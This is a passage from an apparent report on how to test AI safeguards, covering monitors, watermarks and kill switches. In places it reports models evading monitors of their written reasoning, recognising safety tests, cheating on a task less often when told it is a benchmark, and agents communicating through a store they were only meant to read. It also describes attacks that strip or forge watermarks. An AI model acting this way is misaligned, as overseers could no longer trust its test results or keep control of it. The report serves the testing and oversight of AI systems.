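The trials must also resemble real use. If testers try a kill switch only when the servers are lightly loaded, 299 successful trials show only that it works under those conditions. Kaur states formally that without some assumption linking test conditions to real ones, a perfect test result sets no limit on the failure rate in use.

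### Rare events and false alarms

The usefulness of a monitoring system's alarms depends on how common dangerous actions are, as well as on the system's detection rate and false positive rate.

Suppose a monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, and a company applies it to a million actions by AI agents, of which 100 are dangerous. The monitor flags 90 of the dangerous actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Staff receive 10,089 alarms, and fewer than 1% of them are real. If each alarm took half an hour to check, staff would spend about 5,000 hours finding the 90 dangerous actions, and the monitor would still have missed the other ten.

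The same monitor could look excellent in a laboratory test with 100 dangerous and 100 harmless actions. It would raise 90 true alarms and one false one, so the testers could accurately report that 99% of alarms were real. The higher figure would come entirely from the mixture of cases. A test report should therefore give both error rates separately, and anyone who wants to know the share of alarms that are real has to estimate how rare the danger is in actual use.

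For half the alarms to be real, the monitor in this example could wrongly flag only 90 of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about one in 11,000. By the rule of three, a test would need about 33,000 harmless actions without a false alarm to show a rate that low. Such a test is feasible because a company's agents perform harmless actions all day, but someone has to confirm that the actions are harmless.

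The detection rate seems easier to establish, since a monitor that caught all of 29 dangerous actions would put the share of misses below 10%. But real dangerous actions are rare, so testers have to stage most of them, and a monitor may catch the kinds that testers think of while missing others. The same arithmetic applies to a watermark detector that looks for AI-written essays among mostly human ones.

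### Opponents who choose the worst case

Batteries run down and networks drop messages more or less at random, so past trials are a fair guide to future ones. They are a poorer guide when an opponent is looking for failures. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets a harmful request past a safeguard. Testers who try a thousand phrasings at random will miss it about nine times in ten, but a person who finds it can use it every time and post it online.

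A defence can do well in tests with standard attacks and still fail against attacks designed for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks, which trick a language model into forbidden behaviour, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, typically after trying a fixed list of known attacks or a generic attack program. The researchers designed attacks for each defence, using automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Against two of the defences, attacks from a standard collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while attacks designed for them succeeded more than 95% of the time.

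These defences differ from watermarks and kill switches, but any mechanism that somebody has a reason to defeat poses the same testing problem. An average over known attacks measures how well the mechanism stops those attacks, but it is weak evidence about new ones, which attackers will choose because they work.

Security researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is complete and knows how the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of images altered to fool recognition software, treats attempting such an attack as a necessary part of proposing any defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) regards a test against an attacker who does not know about the defence as only a sanity check. It adds that an adaptive attack should almost always do much better than one that ignores the defence,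 so if the two do equally well, the testers probably designed the adaptive attack badly.

Averaging results across attacks can overstate a watermark's robustness. Suppose testers try three attacks on 100 watermarked images, and each attack removes the mark from a different 20. On average, 80% of the marks survive an attack, but only 40% survive an opponent who tries all three on each image and keeps whichever works. The 2018 study recommends counting a mark as surviving only if it withstands every attack.

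Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an opponent knows a system's design, because employees leave, documents leak, and patient people can work out a design by trial and error. A test that gives attackers the design is therefore realistic, even if real opponents seldom start with it. Google researchers argue similarly in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that an attacker who knows which defence is in use will probably optimise against it. An AI system may also have read about the kill switch meant to stop it.

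If every known mechanism fails against an expert with unlimited time, a pass mark set at that level cannot help a regulator judge which mechanisms are better. A watermark that stops casual cheats is also still useful. Test reports should therefore state how strong the opponent was, for example "a student with free online tools" or "five specialists with the design documents and 200 hours". A company should not be able to present the first result as if it were the second.

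The rule of three does not apply to expert attackers because their attempts are not independent. According to Kaur, a specialist who makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, has run one trial. A failed attack is evidence that a mechanism works only if the same team would probably have succeeded against a bad one, so Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a system with a known flaw. In an illustrative calculation, a team succeeds against 90% of bad systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by that team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers to fixed questions, if the harm occurs once in a thousand answers.

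### Why a pass expires

A pass applies to one version of the mechanism, working on one model, against the attacks known at the time. The 12 defences passed their original tests, then failed against better attackers even though the mechanisms had not changed. When developers change a mechanism, the earlier attacks may no longer suit it, so testers have to design new ones.

A safeguard can also become less effective when a company upgrades its model, even if the safeguard itself has not changed. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and adjusted the boundaries for refusing high-risk requests.

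The way people use a model sometimes changes what a test has to cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and gave to a limited number of its own staff. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. OpenAI now argues that tests should match the range and length of real tasks. Its engineers built new tests from the observed failures and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use.

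### Models that recognise a test

AI models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from safety and ability tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell which was which. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and in each family of closed models the newest did best.

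This experiment measured whether models can recognize a test when asked. It did not show that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied represent tests and real use differently in their internal activity. Neo Research also found the ability to recognize tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

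The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations during real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, but in only 5% to 23% of the real ones. The models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although people usually fear that models will behave better when they think someone is watching.

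The researchers think a model's guess about the purpose of the test matters more than whether it notices the test. When models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they respected them 61% of the time. When they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, the figure fell to 23%. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results in opposite directions. Test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and all six models came from one company. Even so, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still of some use for ranking.

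A small experiment on a newer model found the more familiar problem, that a model can behave better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the experimenter added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author spent only a few days on the experiment and calls the result very tentative.

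Anthropic's measurements show that its models are increasingly recognising audits as tests. Investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped the model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the judge found that this awareness influenced a concrete choice in 43% of audit records, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic acknowledges its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

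*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a more reassuring finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' behaviour changes little when the models say they are being tested. But it also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

The main difficulty for a test standard is that the effect of a model suspecting a test varies in size and direction, so adjusting the results by a fixed amount cannot correct for it. Running more trials does not help either. If a model cooperates with shutdown whenever it suspects a drill, 2,995 drills without resistance show with 95% confidence that it resists in fewer than one in a thousand drills, but they do not show how it would behave in a real emergency.

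Testers can make the drill harder to recognise. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI replays real conversations to it with identifying details removed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspect a test about as often in these replays as in real use, which is not true of traditional tests. But when an agent uses software tools, researchers must simulate the tools' replies, and the model may notice inconsistencies. Events that have rarely happened, such as an agent escaping to another company's servers, are also difficult to replay.

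Tests can instead rely less on the model's behaviour. If the switch cuts power to the chips, testers can check the electrical part regardless of whether the model recognises the test. They still have to find out whether the model could interfere with the switch beforehand or move its work elsewhere, and those results could still depend on whether it recognises the test.

### The six elements of a test standard

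Anyone writing a test standard for one of these mechanisms has to decide six things. The table gives example choices for a stop button that must halt an AI agent. The figures are invented, and a regulator might choose others.

| Element | What the writers must settle | Example for a stop button |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The setting, and what opponents know and can do | Unannounced drills on working agents, some with programs running on outside machines; a separate attack by specialists who have the design documents |
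| Metric | What counts as a trial and as a failure | One press is one trial; it fails if any process the agent started is still running after 60 seconds |
| Threshold | The highest acceptable failure rate | 1% |
| Sample size | The number of independent trials and the failures allowed | 299 presses with no failure, or 473 with at most one |
| Confidence level | How sure the regulator wants to be | 95% |
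| Retest interval | When a pass expires | After a year, or sooner if the model or switch changes or somebody finds a new attack |

The threshold, sample size and confidence level depend on one another. Once a standard's writers choose two of them and the number of failures to allow, the third follows. If they set only a threshold of 1%, a company can claim to meet it after 20 trials without a failure, even though that result is compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%.

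The 95% level is a convention that regulators can change. Kaur considers a regulator who judges releasing an unsafe system to be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts out undecided between a failure rate of 0.5% and one of 1%. This regulator would need 915 trials without a failure to be satisfied that the rate is 0.5%.

Even the standard for child-resistant caps, which sets exact percentages, can pass a cap that falls short of them. A cap that only 85% of older adults could open would still reach the required 90% about one time in ten, by chance, depending on which 100 people were on the panel. Regulators may reasonably accept this for a medicine bottle, because a bad cap will annoy people and be noticed. They would probably want better odds for a kill switch, because they hope never to use it and a fault could go unnoticed.

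## Testing watermarks and other content marking

Watermarks are the easiest of the three mechanisms to test in bulk. A company can generate 10,000 marked texts overnight and run its detector on all of them, which is hardly possible with emergency shutdowns. The difficulty is that people rewrite texts, crop pictures and play recordings aloud before the content reaches a detector. Published results depend heavily on how much of this the testers allow.

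### How a detector scores a text

A language model scores each word in its vocabulary before it chooses the next one. (Models work with tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.) In a widely studied design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the watermarking software feeds the preceding word and a secret key into a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest. The software then slightly raises the favoured words' scores. The division changes from word to word, so a reader has no fixed list of suspicious words to look for. A detector with the key repeats the division at every position and counts the favoured words.

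Let T be the length of the text, γ (gamma) the share of the vocabulary that the software favours at each step, and g the number of favoured words that the detector finds. Somebody who writes without the key will use a favoured word about γT times by luck. The detector measures how far the count exceeds that number, in units of ordinary chance variation (the standard deviation):

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

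With T = 200, the length above which the EU's Code of Practice requires a watermark, and γ = 0.5, an unmarked text has about 100 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A marked text with 140 favoured words is 40 above that, so z = 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.7. A detector that flags every text with z above 4 would flag this one. It would flag an unmarked text only about once in 30,000 times.

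If an editor who doesn't have the key replaces half the words, about 70 of the 100 remaining original words are favoured, along with about 50 of the 100 new words by chance. The count falls to 120, z falls to 2.8, and the detector misses the text.

A detector with a lower threshold could flag the same edited text. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 1% of human texts trigger a false alarm, which means z = 2.3, or about 117 favoured words out of 200. At that setting the detector would find about 70% of texts edited this way. At z = 4, which takes 129 favoured words, it would find about 10%. A company could therefore raise its reported survival rate from 10% to 70% without improving the watermark, by accepting about 300 times as many false alarms. Puccetti (2026) notes in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission,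 that a provider with heavy traffic may want no more than one false alarm in a million human texts. That would take about 134 favoured words.

The watermark is easier to detect in longer texts. If the edited text had 400 words and the same mixture, the detector would count about 240 favoured words, which gives z = 4. An unedited text of only 50 words, 35 of them favoured, gives z = 2.8.

The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the editor replaces one continuous half of the text. The division of the vocabulary depends on the preceding word, so replacing a word also removes the signal from the next one. If the editor scatters the replacements at random, only about a quarter of the words still carry the signal, and z drops to 1.4. A scheme that favours the same words throughout avoids this, but makes it easier for an outsider to work out the list.

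A text watermark depends on the model having a real choice between words, so there is little room for one in computer code or in a reply with only one sensible wording. Anthropic warns that text from its model Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the mark when a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks among likely words. A test that uses only the default settings would not detect this.

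### Marks in pictures, sound and files

Pictures and recordings usually offer more room for a hidden signal than text does. In a companion study, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, Fritz (2026) distinguishes methods that alter a finished picture from those that build the mark into the generator. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture. The Tree-Ring method hides a pattern of rings in the starting noise. The detector runs the process backwards to estimate that noise, then looks for the rings. The Stable Signature method retrains part of the generator so that every picture carries the same string of bits, which a separate program can read.

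A mark can lower quality in a way that no single picture shows, so testers have to compare large sets of marked and unmarked output. Fritz gives the example of a watermark that makes a generator produce more dogs than cats.

VideoSeal, a video watermarking method, marks only some frames and spreads the signal to the frames between them. Many recent methods for sound and video train two neural networks together, one to hide the mark and one to find it. They simulate compression and other damage during training so that the networks learn to handle it.

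Testers of audio marks often report the bit error rate, the share of hidden bits that the detector reads wrongly. This differs from the share of marks it misses. Suppose a recording carries 32 hidden bits and processing corrupts 14% of them. The detector still reads about 27 correctly. An unmarked recording would match about 16 by chance, and would match 27 or more less than once in 10,000 times, so a detector that only has to determine whether a recording is marked would do well. A company that needs the exact bits, for example to identify which model made the recording, would have more trouble.

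To create signed metadata, the generator's software computes a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the content changes. It then uses a private key to sign the hash together with a statement such as "generated by model X". Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement and the content are unchanged. The leading format is Content Credentials, from an industry coalition called C2PA.

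The signature protects the record against forgery but does not keep it attached to the file. When a social network re-saves a photograph at a lower quality, the content no longer matches the hash. Many platforms also strip metadata to protect privacy or save space, since C2PA records often exceed 10 kilobytes, which can be more than the picture itself. A screenshot is a new file that never had the record. All of this can happen without skill or bad intent, so a missing record is very weak evidence about whether a picture is real.

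A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that the statement in the metadata is true. According to Fritz, the C2PA specification accepts signatures made with expired or even revoked certificates. A test of signed metadata therefore has to include files with valid signatures and false statements, as well as damaged files.

### What the Code requires companies to test

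The Code of Practice divides technical testing into reliability and robustness. Measure 3.2, on reliability, covers unaltered content. Companies that sign must measure how accurate their detector is on content of different lengths, sizes and subjects, including content that does not carry their mark. As far as possible, they must not reuse material from the system's training or development. Measure 3.3, on robustness, requires the same measurements after the content has been altered in different ways.

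| Condition | Examples in the Code | Effect on signed metadata |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Content of varied length, size and subject, with and without the mark | Stays valid |
| Routine processing in place | Compression, added noise, screenshots, a new file format, swapped words | Signature breaks, or metadata disappears |
| Desynchronising changes | Cropping, rotation, pitch shifts, paraphrase, translation there and back | Signature breaks, or metadata disappears |
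| Re-recording | Printing and scanning, filming a screen, recording a loudspeaker | Metadata disappears |
| Changes to one part | Blurring a face | Signature breaks |
| Deliberate attack | Copying, removing, regenerating or modifying the mark | Easy to remove, hard to forge |

A desynchronising change shifts the content, so the detector looks for the signal in the wrong place. The third column applies when the software making the change does not sign the file again. Metadata alone would fail most of the tests in the matrix, which is why the Code also requires a watermark.

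Companies have to meet these requirements with all their marking techniques combined. That is reasonable, because a reader who wants to know where a picture came from doesn't care which technique identifies the source. But the result depends on the mix of test cases. Suppose a company tests 1,000 images and 700 of them still have their metadata. The combined detection rate is at least 70%, even if the watermark fails on every screenshot. Only a separate detection rate for each row would reveal this failure.

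The Code's glossary also defines the error rate loosely, as the probability that a detector wrongly classifies content as AI-generated. Read literally, this covers only false alarms, so a detector that never flagged anything would have an error rate of zero. Bontcheva and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since Measure 3.2 also concerns how well the detector finds the mark.

Signatories choose the deliberate attacks themselves, based on what they consider plausible in the real world. The Code sets no numerical threshold for any row.

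### How many marks survive

The Commission procured three studies to inform the drafting of the Code, one each on text, audio, and images and video. It released them in May 2026 as *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*. All three concluded, as the Code's drafters later did, that no single technique meets every requirement of Article 50.

The text study includes a few measurements, which Puccetti offers as an illustration of how to score watermarks. They cover six schemes on two small open models, with the threshold set so that 1% of human texts trigger a false alarm. The detectors found 96% to 100% of the marks in unaltered texts of 200 tokens and 83% to 96% in texts of 50 tokens. After software replaced half the words with synonyms, they found 48% to 99.5%, and only five of the 12 combinations of scheme and model stayed above 80%.

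The Unigram scheme, which favours the same words throughout, survived best on both models, as the earlier arithmetic would suggest. The SIR scheme kept 82% of its marks on one model but only 58.5% on the other, so a company could not safely assume that a result from an old model holds for its replacement.

Paraphrasing does far more damage than swapping words, because it also changes their order and number. *VOW* (2026) compared a new watermarking scheme with existing ones and found that none stayed reliably detectable after another language model had rewritten the text. The new scheme's detection rate fell below 10%. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), which covers marks for models that anyone can download, detectors found 25% of one method's marks and 32% of another's after one rewrite, and 12% and 17% after three. These tests again used 200-token texts and a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

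Better design helps watermarks survive small edits. *DMark* (2025) studied diffusion language models, which fill in text in varying order rather than from left to right. Its scheme kept 95% to 97% of marks after an attack altered a tenth of the tokens, while older schemes kept 45% to 53%. A full paraphrase still reduced its best method to 51%.

Longer text can also make a watermark easier to detect after paraphrasing. In follow-up work in 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that their mark was usually detectable in text paraphrased by people once the detector had seen about 800 tokens, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. This fits the formula, in which a weak but steady signal adds up. But for one scheme in *VOW*, detection approached zero as the paraphrased text grew longer.

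In the largest field trial of a text watermark, reported in *Nature* in 2024, Google researchers compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million responses from the chatbot Gemini. The watermark was called SynthID-Text. Users gave marked answers a thumbs up or down about as often as unmarked ones, and the small differences were not statistically significant. This is good evidence that a company can mark text at scale without annoying its users. The trial did not measure how many marks survived once users had copied and edited the answers, which a regulator would also need to know.

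*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) reports a much smaller test of whether watermarks survive rewriting. The researchers generated five texts with SynthID-Text on an open Google model, then had another model paraphrase and summarise each one. The detector found the watermark in four of the five originals and in none of the ten altered versions. Five texts are too few to establish a detection rate, because four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to over 99%. The scores were also very close to the threshold, which the researchers took from a software toolkit. One original scored 0.5201 against a threshold of 0.52. The test mainly shows how easily a verdict can change when there is no agreed threshold.

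Audio watermarks hold up better against digital processing than against playback and re-recording. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect detection on unaltered recordings for two open-source methods. It cites an experiment in which common processing raised the bit error rate of the older method, Audiowmark, from about 3% to about 14%, while a neural method had an error rate of only about 0.5% under similar conditions. But a 2025 comparison by Wen and colleagues found that all available audio watermarks were sensitive to playing a recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again, which the Code lists among typical processing operations.

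Serra and colleagues point out that adding to the list of attacks a watermark must resist can make the marked audio sound worse, because the software has to handle all of them at once. Engineers can embed a stronger signal, but listeners may then hear it. A robustness standard that sets no limit on quality loss would reward watermarks that damage the content they mark.

For images and video, Fritz found no common benchmark and little experience of what real attackers do. Most video watermarks come from copyright protection, and researchers usually test them on short clips. Even VideoSeal weakens when testers combine heavy compression with geometric distortion. Fritz suggests a basic test that compresses each image to two set quality levels, blurs it, resizes it, crops it to the central 80%, and measures detection again after each step. The test would then average the losses into one robustness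 score, which could hide a complete failure on one kind of change.

Tests also need limits on how much marking can reduce quality. Fritz proposes some that are more specific than anything in the Code, though the figures may vary with the use. For example, a marked image should score about 0.95 or higher against the unmarked version on SSIM, a standard similarity scale on which 1 means identical.

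### Forged marks

A mark can also mislead people by appearing on content that shouldn't carry it. Suppose a chatbot writes a polite 200-word letter with 140 favoured words, and a fraudster changes 20 words to turn it into a threat. The count falls only to about 136, and z is still 5.1. The detector correctly finds the company's watermark, and a reader wrongly concludes that the company's model wrote the threat. Watermarks that survive more editing make this kind of forgery easier.

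Puccetti sees a basic trade-off between making a mark survive heavy editing and preventing its forgery. Combining a watermark with signed metadata only partly helps, because a forger can discard the metadata and edit the text. Fritz suggests running both a strict check, to confirm that content is exactly as the company produced it, and a tolerant one, to detect that AI was involved. A test would then need a separate passing threshold for each.

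Forgers may also learn the pattern and write marked text from scratch. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev reported in 2024 that they could both forge and strip leading text watermarks for less than $50, with an average success rate above 80%. For images, Fritz describes how attackers trained a substitute detector and used it to forge marks that often fooled other detectors. The Code requires companies to test whether their systems can detect tampering with a mark, but a company that reported only removal rates could appear to do well by making its watermark more tolerant of changes.

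Misattribution can also happen without any intent to deceive. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), text that a person wrote may test positive when Anthropic's model Claude has only proofread, formatted or translated it. The detector is correct in that case, since Claude did produce those words, but a teacher would be wrong to treat the result as proof of cheating. Article 50 exempts AI that assists with standard editing, but Puccetti notes that it does not define assistance. Without a definition, two testers could examine the same proofread essay and one could record a correct detection while the other records a false alarm.

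### Can somebody always remove a mark?

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a patient attacker can remove any watermark, even without the key. They assume that the attacker can judge whether an altered text is still a good answer, and can make small random changes that often keep it good. They also assume that a long enough series of such changes can turn any good answer into almost any other.

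The argument is that a detector with few false alarms must classify most good answers as unmarked, because otherwise it would constantly flag answers that people wrote themselves. An attacker who keeps making random changes to a marked answer, and discards those that make it worse, eventually reaches a good answer almost unrelated to the original. That answer is very probably unmarked.

Harel-Canada and colleagues replied in 2025 by testing the assumptions in practice. They found that texts kept traces of their origin even after hundreds of changes, and that automated quality judges were right only 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of attempts, or 10% when people checked that the text was still good. Puccetti cites the exchange as a reason to give measurements more weight than theorems.

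The reply does not refute the theorem, because the theorem sets no limit on the attacker's time. The reply shows that one slow method works badly today. It offers limited reassurance for text, since *VOW* found that a single rewrite by a capable model defeated every scheme it tested. Strong models are also cheaper and more widely available now than when researchers designed the first schemes.

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues showed, by proof and by experiment, that generative AI can remove invisible watermarks made of tiny pixel changes by regenerating the image. Their result doesn't cover marks that alter what a picture shows, such as its layout, and these may last longer. Fritz finds it difficult to conceive of a method that fully resists regeneration, and expects a continuing arms race that calls for continuous testing.

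If removal is always possible in principle, no company can meet a requirement that a mark be permanent. California's law allows for this with its clause on technical feasibility. A test can still measure how much effort removal takes and how much it degrades the content.

### Which companies mark their output

A watermark that tests well is useless if generators don't apply it. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. The audit appeared more than a year before the EU duty began, so it measured what companies did without a binding deadline.

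The duty has changed some companies' behaviour. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) states that it, like several other major providers, is adding a text watermark to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide. Google has marked text from Gemini since 2024, according to ETV Bharat's *How AI-Generated Text Can Be Detected Using Invisible Watermarks* (2026), and OpenAI has promised to extend its marks to text under the Code. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that OpenAI also agreed in May 2026 to embed Google's SynthID watermark. Shared techniques would make a common test much easier to run.

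Outsiders can't easily repeat the 2025 audit for text because they would need the detectors. In FIU News' *Will Claude's new AI "watermark" keep us all honest?*, Mustafa Ocal, a researcher at Florida International University, says that Claude's detector works on texts of about five sentences or more and is in private preview. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers and a few researchers and businesses can use it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company plans to widen access over time.

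There is good reason to restrict access to detectors, because anyone who can query one without limit can change a text a little at a time until it is no longer flagged. The Code's access rules for verified experts should still allow independent testing, if companies quickly approve the researchers who apply.

EU institutions knew about the technical weaknesses early on. After negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the European Parliament's *Generative AI and watermarking* warned that watermarking had strong limitations in accuracy and robustness. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, likewise judged that existing techniques did not sufficiently meet the requirements for text, audio, images or video. Lawmakers adopted the duty anyway but softened it with the clause on technical feasibility.

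### Why companies might prefer weak marks

Nemecek and colleagues argue that this approach encourages symbolic compliance. Announcing a watermark improves a company's reputation whether or not the watermark works, and outsiders can rarely check. A robust system costs more. If the company publishes its detector, attackers can practice evading it, and if it keeps the detector private, it has to build and guard a service for approved users. A company that moves first may also lose customers to rivals whose output carries no mark. Early investment can also be wasted if the rules are withdrawn. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked the executive order that had promoted watermarking in the United States.

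The proposed remedy has three layers. The technical layer is a shared library of tests that would apply the same alterations to every watermark, with published scores. NIST would certify results and keep the register, while a faster-moving consortium would write and update the tests. In the audit layer, accredited laboratories would test each system from the outside before release, at intervals afterwards, and after any serious failure. Companies could keep their keys secret by giving auditors access to a detector, or by using a cryptographic proof that the system meets a set threshold without disclosing how it works. The enforcement layer would require certification for sensitive uses such as elections and education, with fines or restrictions for companies that fail or refuse.

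The proposal includes a draft scorecard with numerical thresholds, which the Code lacks. A full score requires a false positive rate below 0.1% on human writing and fewer than 1% missed watermarks under a stated threat model. A text watermark must survive at least 90% of paraphrasing tools. An image watermark must remain detectable at least 95% of the time after compression to 20% quality. At least two independent laboratories must confirm the results.

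By the rule of three, showing that a detector meets the limit on false positives would take about 3,000 human texts with no false alarms, which is easy to arrange. Based on the results in *VOW*, however, every text watermark tested would score near the bottom on the paraphrasing requirement. A legislature that required full marks would in effect prohibit companies from offering text generators. It could instead publish the scores and set a low minimum that rises as techniques improve.

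Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge several objections. New test suites and certifying bodies would take time to build and could slow down small firms and open-source developers. Countries are writing different rules, so a system that passes in one may fail in another. Anyone can modify an open-source model to leave the watermark out, and auditing the original developer would not prevent this. Some people therefore prefer voluntary commitments, which are quicker and more flexible. Nemecek and colleagues reply that companies without enforceable requirements will tend to do the minimum.

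Events since 2025 support part of their argument. Anthropic gives the AI Act as its reason for marking text, and because the duty binds every provider in the EU, companies have less reason to fear losing customers to rivals that don't mark theirs. Google's record fits the argument less well, because it began marking Gemini's text more than two years before the law required it, and published its method. Neither company had to show that its mark would survive paraphrasing.

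## Testing kill switches

A full test of a kill switch interrupts whatever the AI system is doing, including work customers have paid for, so companies have a reason to test it rarely. By contrast, a company can test a watermark on thousands of texts overnight without disturbing anyone. Kill switch testers also have to choose which switch to test, because people can stop a running AI system at several points, and different firms control those points.

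### Where an AI system can be stopped

An AI agent is a model plus an ordinary program around it, often called a harness. The model only produces output. If it requests that an email be sent, the program sends it, using a password that the program holds. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, concludes that people can therefore stop the program by conventional means, such as closing the account or revoking the password, whatever the model produces. But each measure works only at the point where it is applied. The table combines Perez's list of sites with the levels that Feldgoise and colleagues describe.

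| Point | Who usually controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Data centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect every chip that runs the model | Copies on chips elsewhere |
| Data centre | Its owner, or the power company | Shut down one server | Cut power to the building | Copies in other data centres |
| Model service | The company that runs the model | Refuse requests from one job | Stop answering everyone | The agent's program, with instructions it already has |
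| Account | The model company, or a firm whose service the agent uses | Suspend one user | Suspend all users | The same user under a new account |
| Network | Internet provider or network owner | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses | Activity inside the disconnected network |
| Agent software | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider | Remove one tool | Shut down the program's server | The program, if someone or something starts it elsewhere |

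A narrow stop requires knowing the source of the problem. If a customer is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the customer's network address, restricting access to the model or blocking the harness. Whoever gives the order also has to know who controls the chosen measure and how to reach them. A regulator could test the contact details with a telephone call at night.

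The order of the steps matters too. Cutting the power first may destroy the logs that investigators need, and it does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending messages or making payments. Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks and found none that provides for stopping a system at several points at once.

Any fixed list of points will probably go out of date. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that channel might have stopped the agents from working together, but no law that Perez surveyed mentions such a channel.

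### Proof tests in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have decades of experience with devices that should almost never have to operate. A typical shutdown system has sensors, a controller and valves that close when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Engineers usually design the valve to close if it loses power or its signal. Many faults therefore cause an unnecessary shutdown that everybody notices. Other faults, such as a valve that has stuck open, stay hidden until the plant needs the valve to close.

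IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and programmable safety equipment, uses the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a device doesn't work when someone needs it. For devices that operate no more than about once a year, the standard defines four safety integrity levels. At level 1, the device fails between one time in ten and one time in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, up to level 4, where it fails between one time in 10,000 and one time in 100,000.

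No plant has enough emergencies to measure such rates directly. Engineers instead estimate how often hidden faults arise, and carry out a proof test at regular intervals, which means operating the device on purpose to reveal any hidden fault and then repairing it. Let λ (lambda) be the number of hidden dangerous faults per year and T the time between tests in years. Just after a test the probability of a hidden fault is close to zero, and just before the next one it is about λT. It rises in nearly a straight line, so the average probability of failure on demand is

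(0 + λT) / 2 = λT / 2

Suppose a valve develops 0.02 hidden faults a year, or one in 50 years. With yearly tests, its average probability of failure is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, so it would fail in one emergency out of 100. With monthly tests, the same valve's probability of failure falls to about 0.0008, or one in 1,200, because its faults stay hidden for a shorter time. On this figure alone, the valve moves from the boundary between levels 1 and 2 into the range for level 3, but the standard also sets design requirements for each level.

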